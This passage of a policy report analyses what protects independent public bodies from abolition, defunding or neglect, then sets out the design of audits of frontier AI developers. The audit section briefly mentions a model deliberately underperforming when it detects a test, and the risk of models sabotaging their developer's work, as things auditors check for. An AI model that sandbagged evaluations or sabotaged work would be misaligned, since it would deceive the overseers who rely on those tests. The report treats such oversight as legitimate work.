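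Israel's and Hungary's commissioners cost voters almost nothing, yet fared worse than any of the climate bodies. Cost seems to explain why governments abandon targets, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they abolish bodies. They may do that simply because a body criticises them or slows them down. An AI auditor might be safe from objections to its cost, as companies would pay most of the direct cost. But if it also reported on ministers, it would risk being abolished for criticising them or slowing them down.

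Perhaps, then, a policy lasts when it gives people something to lose from its repeal. The Conservatives stopped supporting the Act even though climate policy should fit this theory well. *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040* (Beament) cites an estimate by the economics consultancy of the Confederation of British Industry, the main business lobby, that the net zero economy supports 1.1 million workers and produced £105 billion in 2025. One reason the theory failed here may be that the beneficiaries are protected separately. The owner of a new wind farm can have a contract that fixes its price for up to twenty years, and repealing the Act would not cancel it. The firms with the most money at stake therefore have less reason to defend a committee that writes reports.

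Opponents of the Act are organised too. Left Foot Forward, a left-wing site, links Badenoch's position to gifts of £50,000 and £14,350 from Neil Record, who chairs the campaign group Net Zero Watch. These are small sums for a national party, and Record may just as well have given the money because he liked the party's direction. Votes are a more plausible motive. The former government adviser Michael Jacobs, quoted in The Week, notes that fewer than a fifth of British voters put the environment among their three most important issues. He thinks Labour would lose some of those voters to the Greens and Liberal Democrats if it retreated. The Conservatives compete for votes mainly with Reform, so retreating may lose them fewer votes than holding their position. Heylings cites polling which suggests that the Conservatives lost seats in 2024 partly because of their weaker stance on such issues,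 but her party won many of those seats and benefits from the claim.

Aid charities were also well organised, and had the support of every former prime minister, yet they could not prevent the cut.

Whether a hostile government needed someone else's agreement best explains what happened to these bodies. In Australia, Abbott needed the Senate's agreement and did not get it. In Hungary, Fidesz had enough seats to rewrite the constitution alone. New Zealand has a single chamber, so a united coalition can pass what it likes, and the commission may have survived because the larger coalition partner was not interested in abolishing it. In Israel, the law required an appointment but gave nobody the power to make one when the Knesset failed to act. Britain's upper house saved the child poverty statistics but could not save the targets.

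A parliamentary veto protects a statutory body only from changes that need parliament's approval. Tony Abbott could not abolish Australia's Climate Change Authority without the Senate's consent, but he could leave its posts unfilled. Britain's Climate Change Committee has the same weakness, because ministers control its grant and appointments.

If this explanation is right, the CCC is vulnerable. A Conservative or Reform government with a secure Commons majority could repeal the Act, since by convention the Lords do not block a bill that the winning party promised in its manifesto. A coalition or minority government would need other parties' votes. The committee's survival after the next election may therefore depend more on whether its opponents can govern alone than on how many people supported it in 2008.

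## What protects an independent body from being abolished, starved or ignored?

Political scientists have followed hundreds of public bodies from creation to abolition to see which ones last. Their results suggest that a statute protects a body from abolition fairly well and that fixed terms for its members add little protection. But a body can survive for decades after losing its influence, and these studies do not count the ones that ministers starved or ignored.

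The studies estimate the risk that a body will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. Small differences in this risk compound over time. A body with a 5 per cent risk each year has a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty years, while one with half that risk has a 60 per cent chance.

### Which American agencies last longest

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) covers 423 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By 1997, 250 of them (59 per cent) no longer existed. Lewis's 2002 study reported 62 per cent, but its count of 251 out of 426 also works out at 59 per cent. Lewis did not count a change of name alone as an ending, so Peter Kyle's renaming of AISI in 2025 would probably not have counted.

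Lewis then asked which features were associated with a longer life. In his model each feature has a coefficient β and multiplies the yearly risk by e^β. For creation by statute β is −0.61, and e^−0.61 is 0.54, so agencies created by statute had a 46 per cent lower risk than similar agencies that a president or department created without Congress. The table converts his other coefficients in the same way.

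| Feature | Agencies that had it | Yearly risk of ending |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 42 per cent of the sample | 46% lower |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 39 | 70% lower |
| Limit on members from one party | 23 | 54% lower |
| Fixed terms for its heads | 59 | 37% lower |

The result for fixed terms is the least certain because it passed only a lenient statistical test. Lewis estimates that fixed terms raised an agency's chance of lasting fifty years from 25 to about 35 per cent, while exemption from budget review raised it from 20 to nearly 60 per cent.

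Putting a board or commission in charge doubled an agency's risk of being abolished. Lewis suggests that commissions were easier targets because official reports had often called them slow and inefficient. But a commission whose members had fixed terms, and which limited how many could come from one party, had a risk about 40 per cent below that of an ordinary agency.

Insulated agencies may last longer because they are harder to abolish or because Congress wants to keep them. Lewis prefers the second explanation. He argues that a new president, who arrives every four or eight years, can change an ordinary agency's direction, but the middle of Congress moves slowly, so an agency beyond the president's reach stays closer to what Congress wants. He points out that fixed terms and party limits do almost nothing to make abolition harder, yet agencies with them still lasted longer. This supports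 his explanation, although it relies partly on his weakest result. He also had no measure of the agencies' policies, so he had to assume that insulated ones stayed closer to Congress.

Insulated agencies may also have differed from others at the start. Congress presumably takes the most care over the agencies it values most, and those might have survived under any design. Lewis controlled for whether an agency was a regulator, how large it was, and whether different parties held Congress and the White House when it began, but he could not measure its support among the people it served. He also left out advisory commissions and research institutions, so his results are weak evidence about a body that only monitors government or one that only tests models. In the years he studied, the law still stopped presidents from dismissing most commissioners at will.

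In his earlier study, which concentrated on changes of power, Lewis found that an agency's risk rose by about 67 per cent when the president came from a different party than the one in office at its creation, and roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Creation by statute cut the risk by about half. Multiplied together, these effects imply that a statutory agency under a hostile president still faced about a fifth less risk than a non-statutory agency under a friendly one, if different parties held the presidency and Congress. If the hostile president's party also held Congress, the statutory agency faced nearly 60 per cent more risk. A statute therefore protects an American agency best while its opponents hold only part of the government, as Australia's Senate protected the Climate Change Authority.

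An agency's work often continues after the agency itself is abolished. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Some of the agencies that Lewis counts as ended were replaced by stronger ones, such as the four narcotics offices replaced by the Drug Enforcement Administration.

An agency can also survive while Congress cuts what it does. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied federal programmes rather than agencies. They found that Congress often restructured or ended programmes and significantly changed their funding. They argue that a programme is most at risk when the party make-up of the current Congress is very different from that of the Congress that created it. An AI auditor could survive such a change but lose its testing programme.

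### British bodies and changes of government

Repeal is easier in Britain, so changes of government should be more dangerous to independent bodies there. Greasley and Hanretty expected this in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*. They followed 723 bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 ended, including those merged or replaced. They sorted the bodies by purpose and used a survival model like Lewis's.

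Regulators had about half the yearly risk of bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Bodies that gave expert advice had about three-quarters the risk of those representative bodies, but this difference could have been chance. Bodies with legal powers or their own staff and budgets also did better than purely advisory ones.

The political distance between the government in office and the one that created a body made no difference to whether the body survived. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 12 per cent either way. Governments further to the right ended more bodies when public debt was at normal levels, but they did not target bodies their opponents had created.

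Greasley and Hanretty offer several explanations. British governments may not design bodies to frustrate their successors. The parties may also spare bodies their rivals created because they expect to alternate in power, like the parties in de Figueiredo's model. Or the bodies may adapt just enough to satisfy each new government, which would mean that some of them survived by giving up part of their independence.

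The finding also comes from an unusually stable period. The governing party changed only once in those twenty-three years, in 1997, and both parties held majorities for long periods. The researchers doubted that these conditions would continue.

A second British study points the other way. James, Petrovsky and colleagues examined executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These agencies deliver services for a department and are less independent than the bodies in the first study. Ministers tended to abolish agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially if the agencies attracted a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk of being abolished, and the replacements performed no better. If both results are right, distance from ministers may offer some protection. AISI is becoming famous and, as a research organisation inside a department, looks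 more like the agencies in the second study.

Swedish governments have also reorganised agencies to remove protections their predecessors built in, according to *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traces every agency in the national executive from 1960 to 2014. Anyone designing an independent body should therefore expect its opponents to study its protections for ways to remove them.

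### Ignoring a body

Ministers can ignore an independent, expert body without changing its statute. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced a very large package of unfunded tax cuts, known as the mini-budget, without asking the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) for a forecast. The rules required the chancellor to commission forecasts at least twice a year, one of them for the Budget, but not for every large announcement.

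Investors reacted badly. A Labour minister later told the House of Lords that the lack of scrutiny had been a key factor (Parallel Parliament, *Second Reading (and remaining stages)*, 2024). The minister could quote Jeremy Hunt, a Conservative who had reason to blame his predecessor's methods but no reason to help Labour. Hunt, who took over as chancellor during the crisis, had told the Commons that the damage was partly "caused by the lack of a forecast".

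Labour passed the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024* within about ten weeks of winning the next election. Before a minister announces a "fiscally significant" measure to the Commons, the Treasury must now ask the OBR for a report. If it does not, the OBR must assess the measure anyway. According to the trade site RegFollower, a measure counts as significant if it costs at least 1 per cent of national income (roughly £30 billion) in any year of the forecast. The duty does not apply to an emergency measure that will end within two years.

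An AI statute could copy the most important part of this, the power to report without being asked. It could require the body to publish a report before a minister could exempt a developer from audits or weaken a risk threshold, even if the minister had not requested one. Ministers would want an exception for emergencies here as well. Because they could call a rival country's progress in AI an emergency, the exception would need a time limit, and someone other than the minister would have to judge whether it applied.

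Lenders protect the OBR in a way that they would not protect an AI body. Ignoring the OBR frightened lenders to the government, so the penalty came within days. Markets would not fall the next day if a minister skipped a report on AI safety. In the earlier worked example's terms, lenders supplied much of the cost of breach, c, and an AI law would need another source for it. So far, the 2024 act has applied only to Labour governments.

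Even a body with a guaranteed role can publish a misleading report if ministers withhold information. The OBR has a legal right to any government information it reasonably needs. When it reviewed its March 2024 forecast of departmental spending, it asked the Treasury for internal estimates of spending pressures at three points in the year. The UK government's *Government response to the OBR review of the March 2024 DEL forecast* records that the Treasury supplied and published them. This right helps only if the body knows what to ask for, so an AI statute might also require ministers to disclose certain facts without being asked.

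The OBR also publishes a log of its contacts with Treasury ministers and their advisers, and released one alongside its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2024). A log makes it riskier to ask informally for a finding to be softened, though it does not prevent pressure. A similar log might have helped the American centre's officials in their informal dealings with the White House.

### Cutting its money

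A legislature can end a body by refusing to fund it. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members expert advice on science and technology. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped its funding and the office closed, although Congress never repealed the act that set it up.

The office was on Lewis's list of agencies exempt from normal White House budget review. The exemption kept presidents away from its budget, but its money came from Congress. His 70 per cent figure therefore needs careful reading. More than half of the exempt agencies were government corporations such as Amtrak, the passenger railway, and many of these earned income of their own. Only seven agencies, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission, had the exemption written into their own statutes. Control over money does seem to help. James and colleagues likewise found that British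 agencies had some protection if they depended less on the government's budget. But neither study shows what would happen to a small auditor with no income of its own.

A levy on the companies that a body oversees can fund it. The evidence for levies is thin and includes at least one failure. British apple and pear growers paid a levy for a research council that began in 1989. The industry shrank, a review criticised the council's performance, and in 2003 ministers dissolved it and gave its work to another body. Frontier AI is not a shrinking industry, so a levy on its developers might grow with the work. If Parliament set the rate in the statute, a minister would need a vote to cut the budget.

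The alternative is a multi-year grant. DSIT's spending plan for AISI already looks like one, but the department can move the money. Such a grant binds a minister only if the statute sets the amount or a formula for it, which the Climate Change Act does not. A fixed sum is risky for a body that audits AI, because the cost of testing a new model in four years' time is hard to predict, and inflation or more expensive computing could leave the body underfunded without any decision by ministers.

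### Controlling its members

A hostile government may keep a body but replace the people who run it. Staggered terms slow this down. Suppose five commissioners serve five-year terms, with one seat falling vacant each year. A new president who inherits five opponents needs three vacancies to appoint a majority, which takes up to three years. With seven-year terms, a seat falls vacant about every seventeen months, so the third vacancy could come after the president's four-year term ends.

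In practice, presidents often wait less time to gain control of a board, because commissioners resign and a president who inherits a three-to-two split needs to replace only one opponent. Lewis cites a study by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast that found presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments in about two years on average. Staggered terms thus protected that board for roughly half a presidential term.

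Since the Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter, a president can remove the members of an FTC-style commission at any time. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that people pay too much attention to dismissal. It treats protection from removal as one of several features that shield regulators from political pressure, along with statutory mandates, appeals to the courts and arm's-length procedures for deciding cases. These other features still work after the ruling, and an AI commission would depend on them more heavily, but commissioners who can lose their jobs for an unwelcome decision need more courage to use them.

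A British body can have more protection on this point than an American one. The chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to dismiss the chair of the OBR, and an AI statute could require the same. It could also require support from at least one opposition member of the committee, so that the governing party's majority would not be enough. Lewis's result for party limits is encouraging, although it comes from only 23 agencies. The risk is deadlock, because a party that dislikes the body can reject every candidate for chair and keep the post vacant.

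The Climate Change Committee went two years without a permanent chair, which suggests that vacancies need a separate rule. The statute could keep members in post until their successors arrive. It could also let the remaining members choose a chair if ministers have not done so within six months. Neither rule requires much money or any unusual legal device, and either might have helped Israel's commissioner for future generations last longer.

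### Which features have evidence behind them

The table sets the main threats from government beside the clauses that a statute could use against them.

| Threat | Protection | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition | Creation by statute | American agencies with one had about half the yearly risk |
| Being left out | Power to report and publish without a request | The OBR since 2024, though no hostile government has tested it |
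| Empty replies | Duty on ministers to respond by a deadline | Comparison of a few climate councils |
| Breach of the law | Standing for outsiders to sue | Two British court rulings on climate plans |
| Loss of money | Levy, or a multi-year sum fixed by statute | Indirect, from agencies with more control of their budgets |
| Hostile appointments | Staggered fixed terms | Weak, and much weaker in the United States since June 2026 |
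| One-party control | Appointment by more than one party | Positive, from 23 American agencies |

The duty to reply and the right to sue are the features that most directly hold ministers to account, but the evidence for them comes only from climate policy. Even there, British ministers often gave non-committal replies. A useful duty would require ministers to accept each recommendation or explain why they reject it and what they would do instead. The right to sue gives somebody a way to enforce that duty. It worked in Britain partly because campaign groups had the money and the interest to go to court. An AI statute could name the groups that may sue, or let the body bring a case itself.

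Which protections matter most depends on the body's job. A body that monitors governments is cheap to run, so it is harder to threaten through its funding, but a government can easily ignore it. It most needs the power to publish without being asked and a legal duty on the government to reply. A body that audits companies is harder to ignore if the law bars companies from releasing a model until the audit is done. But it needs a large and expensive staff, and a government could disable it through its budget or its board without mentioning AI safety.

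### Capture by the industry

Companies can also weaken a body from the outside, but an industry may sometimes want a strong regulator. British food regulation is an example. Until 2000 the Ministry of Agriculture was responsible for both promoting farming and keeping food safe. After a decade of scares over salmonella, E. coli and mad cow disease, an official review found that the public had lost confidence in the system. Greasley and Hanretty describe how Tony Blair's government moved food safety to a new, independent Food Standards Agency. Large food retailers stood to gain, because shoppers who trusted the regulator would buy more food.

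The agency soon annoyed people on several sides by refusing to support ministers' claims that organic food was healthier or campaigners' claims that genetically modified food was harmful. After the 2010 election, the new government considered abolishing it, according to press reports. The government kept the agency but took away its responsibility for food labelling, where it had argued against the retailers' interests, and for authenticity, which means checking that food matches its label. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant committee of MPs linked the scandal to these changes.

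This history suggests where an AI auditor would have allies, although it does not prove that retailers persuaded the government to move labelling. Developers that sell to hospitals and banks may want an auditor whose approval their customers trust, so they may defend it. Their support could disappear if the auditor asked for something expensive, such as delaying a release.

The American centre risks repeating the problem of the old ministry's double role, because Howard Lutnick told it both to test developers' models and to defend American firms against regulation abroad. An official who helps a company deal with a foreign government will find it harder to fail that company's model. A levy creates a milder form of the same problem if companies can negotiate how much they pay, which is another reason to set the rate by law.

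Staffing may be the hardest part. Most of the people who best understand how frontier developers build their models work for one or used to, and they may own shares in it. Suppose an engineer holds shares worth £1 million and expects them to triple. If the auditor makes her sell them before she joins, she gives up an expected £2 million gain, which no public salary will replace. If it lets her keep them, writing an honest report could lose her much of that money.

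A common compromise is to let an expert keep her shares in a developer but stay out of any case about that company. This works badly here because there are few frontier developers and they compete with one another. Her shares could rise if the auditor delayed a rival's model, so she would have to stay out of rivals' cases too, which would leave her little to do. A blind trust, where somebody else manages the investments, does not help much if she knows that the trust holds shares in one company and cannot easily sell them.

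Requiring staff to sell their shares in developers is the better rule for anyone who judges a model or sets the standard, even though it will put off some good candidates. The body could soften the rule by giving recruits time to sell and keeping them off audits until they have. People who still hold shares could explain technical matters to the auditors without seeing confidential findings or taking part in decisions. Restrictions on joining a developer after leaving the body would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but each extra restriction makes recruitment harder, and a body without experts would have to rely on what the companies told it.

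AISI's record of finding vulnerabilities in leading models suggests that a public body can attract capable people. AISI does not have to decide whether a company may release a model, so a conflict of interest among its staff would do less damage than at an auditor. Hiring from the industry can also make a body look partisan, as Collin Burns's removal from the American centre suggests.

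## What does an audit of a frontier developer involve, and who should carry it out?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest design for an audit of a frontier developer. The design borrows from financial auditing, aviation, food safety and penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to try to break into their computers. Brundage and colleagues thought nobody had yet built a full system of such audits, so the audit described here is invented and follows their design.

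### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer has published a safety framework, a document that sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. The developer promises that if a model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model or use it internally without safeguards that block requests for such help. A new model is nearly ready, and the developer claims that the model's safeguards are good enough.

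The auditors first set the standard for the audit in a contract, which lists the claims they will check and the laws and industry practices that apply. The contract also lets them widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected. They write down their tests, and what would count as a failure, before they see any results. Otherwise they might be tempted to decide that a bad result did not matter.

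The auditors also have to look beyond the new model, because they could assess it correctly and still misjudge the company. One customer may have a version with weaker safeguards. An engineer may change a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help when software breaks the task into innocent-looking steps. Thieves may copy the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen. The auditors therefore examine the company's models, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions.

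An audit requires extensive access to the developer's models, records and staff. Auditors need a version of the model with the safeguards switched off to find out how much help it could give in the worst case. Records of the company's computing use may reveal a model that nobody mentioned. Incident reports and minutes show how managers decided on earlier releases, and interviews show whether the safety team had enough time to do its work.

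Companies have good reasons to keep much of this secret. The auditors can read the most sensitive material on the company's premises and devices, under a confidentiality agreement, with only part of the team seeing each item. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that saw them could train its model to pass. Secure hardware can hide the model from the auditors and the tests from the company. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

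The auditors measure what the model can do with its safeguards off, and specialists in biology and hacking try to get round those safeguards. The auditors also look for signs that the model performs badly on purpose when it detects a test. They rerun some of the company's own tests and check that customers will get the same model they examined.

An audit might find that the safeguards work in the public product but not in a version that the company's researchers use. The company sees a draft of the findings, corrects any factual errors and can fix the problem before the auditors test again. Its objections go into the record. If it refuses to hand over information about the internal version, the auditors should not assume that the safeguards work there. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*,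 want "insufficient evidence" to be a formal finding, so that no company can pass by withholding documents. They would send disputes about access to binding arbitration.

The company's board gets the full report, and the regulator also gets it where the law provides for that. The public gets a summary of what the auditors examined, what they concluded and how confident they are, with the auditors' statement that the summary is fair.

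An audit's conclusions hold only for one version of the model with one set of safeguards, so they can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated checks would monitor smaller changes. If a change undermined the original conclusion, the company's certificate would lapse until the auditors had looked again.

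### Four levels of assurance

An audit's reliability depends on how long it lasted and how much the auditors saw. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

At AAL-1, *limited assurance*, auditors study one system. They send requests to several versions of it, switch some safeguards on and off, and read a small number of internal documents. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. For most other things, they have to rely on what the company tells them.

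AAL-2, *moderate assurance*, relies mainly on evidence that the auditors gather themselves. They see samples of training logs, records of computing use and the company's unredacted argument that its system is safe, and they interview staff in several departments. This should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked test results, but the auditors could still miss a hidden training run.

At AAL-3, *high assurance*, the auditors stay for years. They can examine every model, including its weights, and any decision or process they choose. They monitor computing use continuously, so they would probably notice a large undisclosed training run. Someone other than the company has to pay them. A company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

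At AAL-4, *very high assurance*, auditors assume that the company is actively trying to cheat and has plenty of money to do so. Several teams work independently and make unannounced inspections. They test samples of hardware for tampering and pay whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think that the United States and China might need such audits to check each other's compliance with an agreement.

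| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

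The costs are very uncertain. They are small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual sales, but large for a public body. Ten AAL-2 audits would use up the American centre's annual funding from Congress. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

Outside evaluations rarely reached even AAL-1 at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators could only send requests to a model and read its answers, as a customer can. They seldom examined how a company made decisions, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. They count a review by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Perhaps a few hundred people worldwide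 did this kind of work full time.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. Judged on access alone, this could qualify as AAL-2 or higher, though Anthropic had said only that it would give the evaluators "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks". Both companies made the promise voluntarily, and according to Kalkar and colleagues, disputes about what the evaluators may publish had already begun.

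### Keeping a promise and making a good one

The hypothetical company could pass its audit because its promise was weak. Suppose its framework required safeguards only if a model could guide a novice through every step of making a weapon without a single mistake. Its models may never meet that condition, in which case every audit would find that the company had followed its framework, even if it had no safeguards.

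Brundage and colleagues observe that companies' safety frameworks often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk and describe the effect of safeguards vaguely. Most existing laws require a company to have a safety policy but say little about what it must contain. British judges faced the same limit when they ruled on the government's climate plans.

To judge whether a framework is adequate, auditors need a standard that the company did not write. Part of that standard is technical, such as the share of attacks that a safeguard must stop. The standard must also set how much risk the public should have to bear, a political question that auditors have no special authority to answer. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals under which governments would set a maximum level of risk and private bodies would find the cheapest way to stay below it. But nobody can yet measure the chance of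 a catastrophe very precisely. Kalkar and colleagues suggest starting with requirements that auditors can already test reliably and adding others as the methods improve.

Until then, auditors should report separately on whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, and say when no accepted standard exists. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", because the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. People could make the same mistake here and take "the company followed its framework" to mean that its models are safe.

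### The case for a government auditor

A government body can have powers that no private firm has, such as demanding documents by law and fining a company that refuses. It can also compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons, which matters when testing whether the model can provide dangerous information. It does not depend on the company for fees or future business, and AISI has shown that a government body can hire good people.

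In their 2024 paper *Public vs Private Bodies*, Merlin Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. They concluded that whether auditors should be public or private depends on how dangerous the product is, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. All three are high for the most capable AI models. They therefore recommended that public bodies participate directly in the tests most critical to safety, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings.

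Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI have gone further and argued for continuous supervision. Government examiners already supervise large American banks this way, following their business all year and raising problems as they find them. The argument for doing the same with AI is largely about speed. A yearly audit could miss several new models, and a fixed rule could be obsolete before anyone enforced it, whereas a supervisor who already knows the company can ask about a new risk the same week. The danger is regulatory capture, because the supervisors would spend every day with the company.

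Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough experts or adapt fast enough. They also worry about giving one institution so much power over AI. A government auditor also has a conflict of interest, because ministers want investment and may want a national company to win. The American centre's experience in 2026 shows how easily the White House can interfere with a testing body that lacks legal protection.

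### The case for auditors the company hires

A developer can hire auditors without waiting for a law. It can choose a biology specialist to check one claim and a security firm to check another, and replace them if they are slow. It may also share more information with auditors it trusts. Penetration testing works in a similar way, as the company and the testers find and fix security weaknesses together. The company wants the testers to succeed because attackers could exploit any weakness they miss.

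That incentive is weaker when the harm would fall on other people. A developer that controls the contract can limit what the auditors see, give them too little time or stop them from publishing. Auditors who want access to the next model have a reason to assess this one leniently. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

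Financial auditors try to limit this pressure by not depending too much on one client. A common warning level is 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An AI auditor would struggle to stay below that. A firm that worked only for five frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would get 20 per cent of its income from every client. It would need a lot of other business, but some kinds create new conflicts. For example, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as a partner for its embedded evaluations. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so a damaging finding could hurt its sales.

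### The case for licensed assessors

An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is a private assessor that a government licenses to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Supporters hope this arrangement will combine private expertise with public control. Several American states have passed laws about IVOs, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require the largest developers to undergo IVO assessments twice a year.

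In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary version. The government would authorise several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods. A developer that met one body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models.

Ball's best argument is that interest groups would try to influence a single government regulator. The companies could capture it because they would know more than its staff, and lawyers, doctors and other professions threatened by AI could press it to hold the technology back. He thinks governments adopt new technology slowly, and that Congress may not fund even a popular regulator properly. His example is the office that enforces export controls on AI chips. The office has support from both parties but old computers and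 too little money. He also expects companies to share secrets more readily with a neutral private body. He does not claim that governments cannot find experts, since the British and American institutes had hired well.

The most reckless developer can stay out of a voluntary scheme. Competition between assessors could also recreate the credit-rating problem, because developers would prefer whichever body was easiest to satisfy. Ball says his design includes safeguards against this, but they would have to be strong because legal protection is a valuable reward. Brundage and colleagues, including Ball, warn that giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

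Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of assessor away from the developer. One body would license IVOs and inspect their work. A separately governed administrator would collect compulsory fees from developers and choose an IVO for each assessment. It would pay the IVO for completing agreed stages, regardless of the findings. IVOs would still compete for assessments, but an independent committee would judge their bids on quality before price. A developer could object that an IVO was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but could not pick a replacement. An IVO that leaked secrets could lose its licence and face legal penalties.

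Kalkar and colleagues also want each finding to apply to one system in one use, such as a tutoring program in schools, rather than to a developer as a whole. That suits a hospital deciding whether to buy a product, but it doesn't suit audits of frontier developers, because a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company. The design Brundage and colleagues propose is therefore better on this point.

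The main drawback of the scheme is the time it would take to set up. It needs a licensing body, a fund administrator, bodies to certify individual evaluators, and laboratories to check that the tests work. Most of these do not exist or have no mandate, and developers will release many models before they are all in place.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that how auditors are paid affects their honesty comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The most polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

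Researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. One group carried on as before. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. The plants' pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the fall came from the worst polluters. In 2015 the regulator adopted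 random assignment as policy.

The experiment tested several changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. The plants' owners also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could close the plants. Without penalties, making the audits more truthful might not have reduced pollution.

Auditors reported much more honestly when the companies they audited no longer chose or paid them, and the same should be true in AI. It would also be useful to repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests, which AISI could do.

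Other parts of the design would be harder to copy. An engineer can measure smoke and compare it with a legal limit, but two competent AI auditors may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas there are only a few frontier developers and a handful of qualified auditors, so random assignment would often send the same people back to the same company. It might also send a cyber specialist to assess biological risks, unless the draw were limited to qualified teams.

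Auditors' closeness to company staff may bias them more than money does, and central payment would not reduce that closeness. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that AI evaluators and company staff often share friends, careers and ideas about which risks matter.

### Arthur Andersen and the auditors' auditor

American financial auditing shows what can happen when a profession polices itself. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that hid its debts and collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as an investigation approached, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years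 later, but by then the firm's clients had left.

At the time, large accounting firms checked the quality of one another's work. Deloitte reviewed Andersen's practice and gave it a clean report around the time Enron fell. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board sets auditing standards, inspects the firms and can fine them or ban them from auditing listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year. The act also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

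Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, approves the board's budget. But the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, a much smaller change than the one in Gujarat.

In 2023 the board found that 46 per cent of the audits it inspected lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, and in 2024 the figure was 39 per cent. The board concentrates on riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Two decades after the reform, inspection still uncovers bad work but has not eliminated it. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with several governments appointing its members so that none could control it alone.

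In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The provision failed because the Senate's rules did not allow it in a budget bill.

### Dividing the work

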